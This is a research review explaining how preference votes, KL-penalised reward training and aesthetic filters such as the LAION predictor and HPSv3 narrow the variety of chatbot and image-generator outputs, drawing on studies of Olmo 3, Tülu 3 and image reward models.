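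How much annotators agree about visible faults, such as distorted hands, depends on how researchers ask about them. When Eldesokey and colleagues' annotators gave each picture one overall rating for such faults, agreement was only 0.39. It rose to 0.82 when they painted over the faulty areas instead. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from combining several observations into one number rather than from different standards.

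Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, likewise found that people can easily recognise incorrect anatomy, and that overall ratings of a picture were strongly correlated with judgements of its anatomy. A reward model trained on general votes therefore probably learns, in part, to avoid extra fingers. Raters agreed more than chance would predict on every quality they judged, including beauty. But only one person rated each pair of pictures, so the researchers had to compare ratings of whole image generators, and two people could agree about which generator is better and still prefer different pictures.

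Agreement is weaker for style. Eldesokey and colleagues asked whether pictures matched a named landmark, character or artistic style, and agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 depending on how they asked. These questions have something like a correct answer, because annotators can look at examples of the style. There is less reason to expect agreement on whether someone likes the style.

A second argument for a single score is that the generator needs some default for whatever a request leaves open. Without pooled votes, the company's staff would choose the default, or it would be whatever was most common in the training data, and neither has a better claim to represent users. A compromise can also be a good default. In the four-style example, nobody ranks D below second, and when D is compared with any one alternative, two thirds of people prefer D. If they like D almost as much as their favourites,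 the company would be right to choose it.

This argument supports giving D, as a starting point, to people whose tastes the company doesn't know, but not to someone whose earlier choices show that they prefer A. Brodkey and colleagues point out that services with user accounts often have such information and can respond differently to different people. The argument also cannot show that D is popular enough to be the starting point, because the votes would be the same if people only tolerated it.

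The balance between shared standards and personal taste may also shift as generators improve. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which describes an earlier image reward model, reports that raters agreed less when the generators they compared were closer in quality. Once most pictures have legible signs and normal hands, raters have fewer obvious faults to vote against, so more of their votes will probably reflect personal taste, which a single score represents poorly.

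## How training on the score narrows what a model produces

A reward model's scores affect a generator only once a developer trains the generator to raise them. If a high score were the only goal, the best strategy would be to produce the highest-scoring output every time, even if another output scored almost as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure towards a single output to the goal of maximising the average score. Developers usually counter the pressure with a penalty that keeps the generator close to how it behaved before this training. The variety that remains depends on the size of the penalty, the gaps between the scores and how varied the generator's outputs were to begin with.

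### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model produces output y, π(y) the tuned model's probability of producing it, and r(y) its score. Training looks for the π that maximises

average score under π − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved. It is the average, over the outputs that the tuned model produces, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. β sets how strongly training penalises movement. It is unrelated to the β in Gölz and colleagues' distortion bounds, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer.

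In the earlier example of four picture styles, D is everyone's second choice and scores 0.69, while A, B and C score 0. A generator that starts by producing each style a quarter of the time has an average score of 0.17 and no penalty. Switching entirely to D would raise the average score to 0.69 but make D four times as likely as before, a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39. At β = 1, the total would be 0.69 − 1.39 = −0.70, which is worse than the 0.17 from not changing at all. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.14, so producing only D gives a total of 0.55, which is better than not changing.

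The best policy lies somewhere between these extremes, and an exact formula gives it:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this solution in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train a generator directly on people's comparisons. Their method, DPO, therefore has the same target as training on a score.

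For the four styles, exp(0.69/β) is the same as 2 to the power 1/β, which gives these results:

| β | How often D appears for each A | Share of D | Share of each other style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 91% | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

At β = 1, the generator produces D twice as often as A, matching the two-to-one vote for D. Any smaller β exaggerates the vote. At β = 0.1, A turns up about once in a thousand pictures, although a third of the raters prefer it to D. This can happen even when the raters are honest, the scores fit the average votes exactly, and the training works perfectly.

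When two outputs have equal scores, the formula keeps them in their original proportion, so the rarer one stays rarer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for every correct answer, the objective itself tends to specify a target concentrated on a few likely answers, even when many others would be acceptable. This concentration is usually called mode collapse.

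The formula describes where perfect training would end. Real training may stop well short of that, because a developer runs a limited number of training steps and training can't adjust the probability of each output independently of the others. The table is therefore best read as showing the direction of the pressure and how quickly it grows as β falls.

### Typicality bias

D's lead reflects a real preference, since most people like it better than each alternative. Training on preferences can also narrow a model's output when the answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, raters' tendency to favour familiar text. They draw on psychological research which found that people come to like what they have met often and judge easy-to-read statements to be truer.

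Because a base model has learned to predict existing text, the probability it gives an answer is a rough measure of how typical the answer is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore describe the score as

r(y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. When this score goes into the solution above, the second term becomes π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Combined with the π_ref(y) already there, it gives

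π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and squaring the shares and rescaling them gives about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5, and the first joke takes 97 per cent. Raters need only slightly prefer the familiar joke for this to happen, because the three are otherwise equally good. In the paper's illustration, a chatbot asked five times for a coffee joke replies each time that the coffee went to the police because it got "mugged".

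Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested raters for this bias using HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. Then they calculated how probable each answer was, per token (a word or part of a word), under two large base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

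Part of the measured α may be a reward for good writing, because two equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more useful. The value of 0.57 also can't be combined with a company's β to predict how far its model will narrow, because α comes from probabilities per token and the formula needs the probability of the whole answer. In addition, the derivation treats the base model as the starting point, whereas developers usually begin preference training from a model that they have already tuned on example answers. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that the bias exists and favours familiar text, but it gives little indication of how much of any model's sameness comes from that bias.

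### Early comparisons

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of preference training directly by comparing a model before and after it. They used LLaMA 7B, a small language model by today's standards. They first trained it on example summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further with a reward model built from about 64,000 choices by hired annotators. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After preference training, the 16 summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences from the summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference.

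The second version began as a copy of the first, so the preference stage must have caused the drop. But initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, worked badly on longer answers.

They also tried a stronger penalty, which reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, although the formula implies it should preserve more. They don't explain why. The result suggests that a company can't count on raising β to restore variety.

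Kirk and colleagues' main comparison started after the models had been trained on examples, so it couldn't show how much variety that stage had already removed. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) followed models through the whole training sequence. They found that training on examples and training on rewards had different effects on the spread of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished outputs. The kind of variety a researcher measures can therefore affect which stage looks more responsible.

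### Losses at each stage

The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these copies in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to track three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, all trained from the same base. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both were trained on examples, then with DPO, then by reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and programs to stories, and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning.

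| Version | Examples | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Preference training accounts for about a third of the total loss of variety in Instruct but very little of the loss in Think.

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the examples each version was trained on. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models, and it took on their narrow range. Instruct's examples came from more sources. Think had little variety left to lose by the time it reached preference training, so the −4 doesn't show that preference training is harmless. The two versions are also hard to compare because Instruct's example stage started from the already narrowed Think model and partly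 widened its range again. They reached nearly the same level through different sequences of training, so it is risky to treat the figure for any one stage as that stage's independent effect.

The models mainly lost variety in meaning. In their stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by wording alone, the stories would have seemed more diverse.

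Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the fall in variety remained when they compared only correct answers. It was less than 10 per cent for one set of programming problems, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, and 83 per cent for instructions about an answer's format. Stories cannot be checked for correctness, but an AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories, and the judge did not prefer its stories to the base model's.

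*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu reached a different conclusion about the stages, finding that training on examples preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After the full training, 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in one test each got answers that all meant the same thing. Different training data could explain the disagreement, since Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage at which diversity is lost depends on the data, even within one family of models.

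### Sameness already present in the base model

Training may also expose habits that a model learned much earlier. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) first sampled Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models at successive stages of training, collecting 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. The answers were already very similar after training on examples, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only modestly more so. The requests with the most uniform answers after the example stage were almost the same as those with the most uniform answers at the end. The comparison left out the base models, which can't follow the requests reliably, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity the example stage added.

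In their next experiment, Fortier and colleagues used metaphors to address that gap. They tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. They asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of those subjects. For four of the five, it produced one comparison clearly more often than any other, such as a river for time, although no tuning example contained that pairing.

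Fortier and colleagues also tested how easily one new example could change the model's favourite metaphor. Adding a single example of the existing favourite raised its share to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the subject. Adding a single example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and 48 per cent of the metaphors for time still used a river. They conclude that examples can only amplify existing habits. Their results suggest something weaker, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time once the data contained five to seven copies of it. Real training sets can contain far more repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

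In one test, Fortier and colleagues narrowed a model's output without training it further. When they gave the Llama 3.1 8B base model the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", its completions compared time to many things, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, 87 per cent of the completions compared time to a river. For the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models, the usual comparison was a thief, in 85 and 76 per cent of cases.

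A base model has learned from many kinds of writing and continues whichever kind the opening words suggest. The cheerful opening seems to select the voice of a helpful assistant, who offers well-known metaphors. Post-training makes that voice permanent. On this reading, the base model can produce both varied and uniform writing, and later training determines which users normally get.

These results only partly fit typicality bias. Among equally good answers, the formula sharpens the base model's probabilities but keeps them in the same order. Fortier and colleagues found that the most common metaphor sometimes changed between the base model and the tuned versions, which sharpening alone can't explain. Their evidence is also narrow, because the training experiments used one small model, one type of request and five subjects. The team didn't examine the original training data to see where the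 most common metaphors came from.

### One model before and after preference training

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, make a stronger case against preference training. They wanted to know whether several copies of a chatbot could act as independent forecasters, which they can do only if they don't all make the same mistakes. They measured the correlation between the copies' errors on questions with one right and one wrong answer. A correlation of 1 means the copies always fail on the same questions, and 0 means one copy's failures don't help predict another's.

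They compared versions of Tülu 3 with and without the DPO stage. DPO raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A second pair of models, from Princeton, showed a larger rise, but the version without DPO answered barely better than chance, so the size of that rise means less.

Begin and colleagues convert these correlations into a number of independent forecasters. For ten copies with error correlation ρ, it is 10 / (1 + 9ρ). Applied to their figures for the 8-billion-parameter models, the formula gives:

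| Version | Error correlation | Ten copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 0.36 | 2.3 forecasters |
| Tülu 3 after examples | 0.56 | 1.7 forecasters |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.80 | 1.2 forecasters |

Preference training clearly made the copies more alike. But even before any post-training, the ten copies were already most of the way to being equivalent to a single forecaster, because they all have the same knowledge and the same gaps in it. The comparison between the first and second rows is rougher than the one between the second and third, because the base model needed examples in its prompt before it could answer.

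Fortier and colleagues studied Tülu 3 at the same two sizes and found that DPO made only a modest difference. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Answers to an open-ended request share a topic and, after the example stage, often an idea, so their similarity has little room to rise. Errors on two-choice questions show how consistently a model picks the same answer. If a model picks the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time before preference training and 95 per cent afterwards, its copies will fail together much more often, even though it always had only two answers to choose from. Begin and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that preference training makes a model's choices more consistent, but weaker evidence about the range of jokes or stories the model can write.

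### Sampling settings

A chatbot selects each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At a low temperature it nearly always selects the most likely token, and at a high temperature it selects unlikely tokens more often. Some of the sameness in a chatbot's outputs could therefore come from a low temperature instead of from training.

Begin and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own tuned version of the model. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation between errors from 0.85 to 0.54 and left accuracy at about 70 per cent. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62 per cent. A company that sets the temperature low will therefore make its model seem narrower than it is. But temperature can't explain the differences between training stages in Karouzos and colleagues' study,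 which used the same settings throughout.

Some collapse is also too severe for temperature to reverse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of attempts at tasks where they should have picked every option equally often. In some cases, the gap between the most likely option and the others exceeded 14 on the logarithmic scale that models use, which means odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve a gap of 14 but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The study links this collapse to training on instructions, a broader category than training on preferences.

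### How much of the narrowing comes from preferences

Before-and-after comparisons by Kirk and colleagues and by Begin and colleagues show that preference training causes some narrowing. Its share of the total narrowing varies too much between models to give a general figure. In Olmo 3, preference training removed between 4 and 23 per cent of the base model's variety, out of a total loss of about two thirds. Many of the models' favourite answers appear to come from the original training data, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) mentions other contributors, such as how developers group data into training batches.

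Training on examples seems to be responsible for more of the loss of variety in Olmo 3, but it doesn't have to narrow a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tuned four small chatbots on real people's answers to three large social surveys. They measured how often two answers to the same question matched, both for each model and for people. Before tuning, three of the four models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. A model trained on examples learns to reproduce their spread, so the variety of its output depends on the variety of the examples.

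Preference training behaves differently, because its target is more concentrated than the votes whenever β is small. Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more preference data does not remove causes of this kind. A million more votes on the four styles would confirm D's score of 0.69, but the generator would still produce D 99.7 per cent of the time at β = 0.1.

The division between examples and preferences is also less clear than it looks in the tables. Instruct's examples included answers from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with reward models. If that training had narrowed GPT-4's answers, Instruct would have learned some of the narrowing from the examples, and Karouzos and colleagues' method would have counted it as an effect of examples.

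A second complication is that the preferences came from different sources. Kirk and colleagues used choices made by people, but Olmo 3's preference data included pairs that GPT models had judged. Much of the recent evidence is therefore about the effects of the training method, whatever the source of the preferences. None of these experiments compares a model trained on its users' own clicks with an otherwise identical one trained without them.

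### One prompt and many

The formula for the tuned model applies to each prompt separately, so outputs can be narrow for each prompt and still vary greatly across prompts. A picture generator that almost always uses style D for "a cat" may still produce a charcoal drawing for "a cat in charcoal", and a chatbot that almost always tells the same joke about coffee may tell a different one about tea.

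Kirk and colleagues tested this by taking one summary from each of their 500 posts. Preference training made these summaries more alike too, but the effect was much smaller than for summaries of a single post. They also used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries, without training the generator on the scores. On the measures of wording and meaning, variety across posts stayed the same or rose. Selecting high-scoring summaries therefore can't by itself explain the drop in variety, so some of it must come from the training.

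Users can get different outputs by changing their prompts only if the model still follows what they ask for. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that strong training can weaken a model's ability to do this. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which the two answers express opposite values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group. They trained three language models on examples that always favoured one side, and repeated the experiment with preference methods on two of them. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at answering from the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. With the preference methods, this decline was greater when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

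In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested point of view. When Dierking and colleagues trained the models only to match answers to the values they expressed, the models regained much of their ability to follow instructions, while the default stayed mostly the same. The models also kept this ability for longer when they wrote their own answers than when they picked from a list.

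Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training data one-sided, and say the experiment isn't meant to describe commercial chatbots, whose training mixes many aims. The experiment separates two problems that look the same in a model's default answers. The model may have a narrow default but still follow instructions, in which case a user can get something different by asking for it. Or it may have lost the ability to recognise the alternative, in which case a more detailed prompt may not help.

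## The taste built into image generators

Raters' tastes can enter an image generator before preference training as well as during it. Some developers choose the images a generator will learn from using a program that scores them for beauty. During preference training, a reward model may then score the generator's own pictures. Both programs learn from the ratings of particular people, whose tastes can then affect pictures for millions of others.

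Comparing the base model with the tuned model, as in the previous section, would not reveal the effect of such a filter, because both models learned from the filtered images.

### Filtering the training images

One widely used filter is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, made by LAION, a non-profit that creates open datasets. It estimates how much people would like an image, with scores mostly between 1 and 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this selection. Researchers also use the predictor to grade generated pictures. Developers now disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to tell how far current generators depend on it.

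In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined the predictor's scores for LAION's selection and two art collections. They mainly looked at which images scored 6.5 or more, a cut-off researchers commonly use for high quality. Only about 625,000 of LAION's 1.2 billion images reach it.

Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 passed. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours, and most were realistic landscapes or portraits. No image from the museum's African, Oceanian, Egyptian or Islamic collections passed, so a developer who applied this cut-off would lose them all. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as an "imperial gaze", which judges all art by western taste. They also note that the predictor scores flat pictures higher than objects, and those collections hold many objects. Only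 one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts passed, so we can't tell from the museum results how much of the gap comes from culture and how much from the type of object.

The other collection, WikiArt, allows a cleaner comparison because it consists mainly of western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The predictor gave scores of 6.5 or higher to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who both painted French city scenes. One of Pablo Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 did. About 12 per cent of cityscapes reached 6.5, compared with none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

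The predictor seems to give high scores to recognisable scenes, whether or not they look like photographs. Impressionist paintings scored as well as Realist ones, and Japanese prints did well in the museum collection, so Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that the predictor measures photorealism doesn't quite fit.

How much of Picasso's work stays in the training data depends heavily on the cut-off. Half of his works scored above 5.5, so a developer using LAION's lower limit of 4.5 would keep at least half of them. But researchers often use the 6.5 set to tune a generator after its first training. Such a generator could learn about Cubism early on and then get almost no examples of it in the stage that shapes its final look.

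In LAION's own selection, captions mentioning women appeared in the 6.5 set more often than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. This is a rough measure, because the captions come from web pages and don't always say who is in the picture. Krea, which makes image-generation tools, also found that the predictor favoured pictures of women, along with blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images, in a 2025 article quoted at length in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025). In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) noticed a strong preference for oil paintings.

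All these findings concern the images the filter selects. Taylor and colleagues did not train one generator with the filter and another without it, so the audit can't show how much of a generator's style comes from the predictor.

### Whose ratings trained the filter

Schuhmann trained the predictor on three collections of ratings:

| Collection | Images | Raters | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
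| AVA | 255,530 contest photographs | Members of the website DPChallenge | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 LAION volunteers | 1 |

In the Simulacra collection, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 per cent of the ratings. Its documentation warns that the raters probably live mostly in the United States and Europe, and that their tastes will lean towards science, fantasy and the "nerdy". The photography contests ran on an English-language site between 2002 and 2012.

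Schuhmann included each collection once because that gave the best results according to his "subjective taste", and chose the predictor's design by looking at the images it selected. He encouraged others to improve the predictor and described it as part of an ongoing area of research. The predictor became a common standard because other developers adopted it.

The three collections measure different things. DPChallenge members voted on how good a photograph was for a contest with a set theme, such as skies, while the other raters said how much they liked a picture. The 2012 paper that introduced AVA found that photographs in contests on negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A predictor trained on those scores could therefore mark a picture down for its subject, even if the photographer handled it well.

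They also found that the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional, for example because they used a technique in an innovative way. The predictor learned only the average vote. If half the voters give a photograph 9 and the other half give it 3, its average is 6, the same as a photograph that everyone rates 6, and it falls below the 6.5 cut-off. Averaging therefore puts unusual work at a disadvantage even when it has many admirers.

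### Reward models that learn from agreement

Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3, a reward model for generated pictures, on about 1.5 million comparisons. They handled the ratings much more carefully than Schuhmann did, but their quality checks also favoured pictures that people agree about.

Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, and their choices agreed 80 per cent of the time. To become an annotator, a person had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs. This is a demanding test of personal taste. If the agreement figure means that each artist sided with the group 80 per cent of the time, a typical artist from the group would fail the test about 37 per cent of the time.

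Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair, and Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. The resulting score therefore reflects the preferences the annotators shared more than an average of everyone's taste.

The paper reports that 88.95 per cent of the annotators were aged 18 to 40, and suggests that this group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers" well. But its limitations section states that the researchers did not collect annotators' ages, so the figure is hard to rely on, although it gives no reason to think that older people were well represented.

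The instructions may have mattered as much as the choice of annotators. Annotators were asked to consider detail, artistry and beauty, and told "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Someone following these instructions could reasonably choose a beautiful picture over one that matched the request better.

About a tenth of HPSv3's training data came from Midjourney users, whose choices among sets of four pictures were visible on the chat service Discord. Unlike the volunteers in Midjourney's ranking rounds, these users had not signed up to rate images, and they had little chance of foreseeing that their choices would help train another organisation's reward model.

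Ma and colleagues also showed that different reward models can change the same generator in different ways. They tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four reward models, using the same settings and number of training steps. The copy tuned on HPSv2, an earlier version of HPSv3, often added decorative lights and accessories that the request hadn't mentioned. The copy tuned on HPSv3 did this less and had more natural colours. The researchers give only example pictures, and they have an interest in HPSv3 looking good. But since the copies started identical, the reward models are the most likely cause of such differences.

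### Requests for unpolished pictures

A reward model's taste matters most when a user wants something that its raters usually dislike. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with 300 ordinary image captions. They had a language model turn each caption into a new request for the same subject with features people usually mark down, such as bad lighting, clashing colours or a lack of detail. Ten image generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the new request.

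An AI judge decided which picture in each pair fitted the new request better. Guo and colleagues gave the request and both pictures to six reward models trained on preferences, and to two programs, BLIP and CLIP, trained only to match images with text. The table shows how often each one gave the judge's choice the higher score. The middle column shows whose choices it was trained on, based on Ma and colleagues' survey of the datasets.

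| Scoring model | Source of preferences | Agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 97% |
| CLIP | None | 91% |
| PickScore | Users | 85% |
| HPS | Users | 84% |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 76% |
| MPS | Annotators | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | Annotators | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Mostly annotators | 38% |

The reward model HPSv3 did worse than random guessing, usually giving the higher score to the conventionally attractive picture even though the request asked for something else. The requests were not too difficult for this kind of model, since several of the reward models started from BLIP or CLIP and got worse at the task after training on preferences.

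The results also vary more than Guo and colleagues' general argument against aesthetic training implies. PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, the OpenAI model they used as an outside check. The two reward models trained on users' choices did better than all those trained mainly on annotators' choices. One possible explanation is that users judging pictures they asked for care more about getting what they wanted than annotators do when they follow instructions to judge other people's requests. However, the six models differ in many other ways, and about a third of HPSv3's data came from users.

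The experiment relies heavily on the AI judge, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, which had also written the requests. Its verdicts agreed well with human ratings, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This makes it a reasonable judge of whether a picture has the bad lighting someone asked for, but its verdicts don't show whether the picture works as art.

Guo and colleagues also compared generators before and after extra training. DanceFlux is a version of Black Forest Labs' Flux Dev trained further on scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64 per cent of cases, the judge found that DanceFlux's picture for the unpolished request fitted that request no better than its picture for the ordinary caption. Asking for an unpolished picture lowered Flux Dev's average HPSv3 score by 3.2 points but DanceFlux's by only 1.1, so the extra training had made it harder for users to avoid the polished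 look.

A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore produced more polished pictures than the original, but it was not significantly worse at following the requests for unpolished ones. This matches the distinction that Dierking and colleagues' work on language models suggests between a narrow default and a weaker ability to follow instructions. DanceFlux appears to have both problems, while the PickScore version mainly has a more polished default.

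Google's Nano Banana was especially good at making unpolished pictures on request. Its HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points when it was asked for one, the largest drop of the ten, and Guo and colleagues found that it could also make excellent conventional pictures. A generator can therefore have an attractive default and still follow unusual requests. Because Nano Banana is closed-source, outsiders can't tell which part of its training is responsible.

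### Emotions, photographs and paintings

In another test, Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana to make pictures of happy people, then edited the faces to look angry, afraid or sad, trying to leave everything else unchanged. They gave each reward model both versions and a request for the unhappy one. HPSv3 scored the requested version higher in only 19 per cent of cases for anger, 32 per cent for fear and 44 per cent for sadness. BLIP did so in 96, 79 and 95 per cent of cases respectively.

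Some generators showed a similar bias. The researchers wrote 30 emotionally neutral requests with a blank for an emotion, filled the blank with each of four emotions, and used BLIP to score how well the resulting faces showed the requested emotion. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for every emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness but between 0.27 and 0.36 for anger, fear and sadness, so its extra training had made happy faces easier to get and unhappy ones harder. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found that generators tended to produce negative emotions instead, so this bias probably depends on the generator.

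For real photographs, they used AVA, the contest collection that had helped to train LAION's predictor. They used language models to find 2,928 pictures in it that appeared to use blur, grain, harsh exposure or other rough effects on purpose, and to describe each one. A generator then made a clean picture from a description that left out the effect. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the full description and rated the clean one 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. For photographs with the look of damaged film, the gap was 13.2 points. Training a generator to raise this score would strongly favour leaving out the effect, even when a user had asked for it.

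Guo and colleagues then scored about 10,000 real paintings. The paintings averaged 5.86, lower than pictures from most modern generators, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. This is weaker evidence than the photograph test, because training determines only the differences between scores for pictures with the same description. The paintings and the generated pictures had different descriptions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, even though BLIP confirmed that the paintings matched their descriptions.

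Some people would defend a polished default because it pleases most users. Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general preferences when the user hasn't specified anything, but they object when it overrides an explicit request. Their results best support this narrower objection. Guo and colleagues also suggest that users will gradually adapt to the generator's taste, which they call "reversed alignment", but they did not study any users to test this.

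### Krea's explanation of the "AI look"

People who use image generators often complain about an "AI look". *the rise of opinionated models* describes it as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's work, also lists bland compositions and oversaturated colour.

Krea offered three explanations in 2025. Developers focused on measurable skills, such as following complicated requests and writing legible text, and neglected style. They also relied on the same few aesthetic scorers, including LAION's predictor, so their models picked up the same biases. Finally, they trained models on the combined preferences of people with different tastes. In Krea's example, one user likes high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings. A model trained on either person's choices could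 become good at that style, but a model trained on both would satisfy neither person.

Krea limited the last argument to matters of taste. It considered large and varied data helpful for anatomy, legible text and following a request, because these have a right answer. This fits the earlier evidence that raters agree much more about spelling and distorted hands than about style. The two-user example resembles the four picture styles, where the winner was everyone's second choice.

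Averaging explains only part of the AI look, and the scorers' shared biases account for its details better. A compromise between fashion photography and minimalist drawing has no obvious reason to include waxy skin, but Krea found that LAION's predictor favoured soft textures, blurred backgrounds and bright images. HPSv3's data are also evidence against simple averaging, because Ma and colleagues had removed the pairs on which tastes conflicted. A quality that many people prefer in a quick comparison, such as brightness, can still become tiresome when every picture has it.

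There may also be a technical cause. According to the notes on Krea's work, many aesthetic scorers use programs that process low-resolution images. Pores and fine hairs can disappear when a picture is shrunk, so such a scorer might have little basis for scoring natural skin above waxy skin. The Krea material includes no experiment that separates these causes.

### Replacing the average with one taste

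Krea's solution in 2025 was to choose a style deliberately. The notes on its work, under the heading "The art of mode collapse", describe a first stage of training that covers as many styles as possible and later training that narrows the range. Krea built FLUX.1 Krea this way with Black Forest Labs, and Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes the result as having "a very specific, curated visual feel". According to Guo and colleagues, the taste was the Krea team's own.

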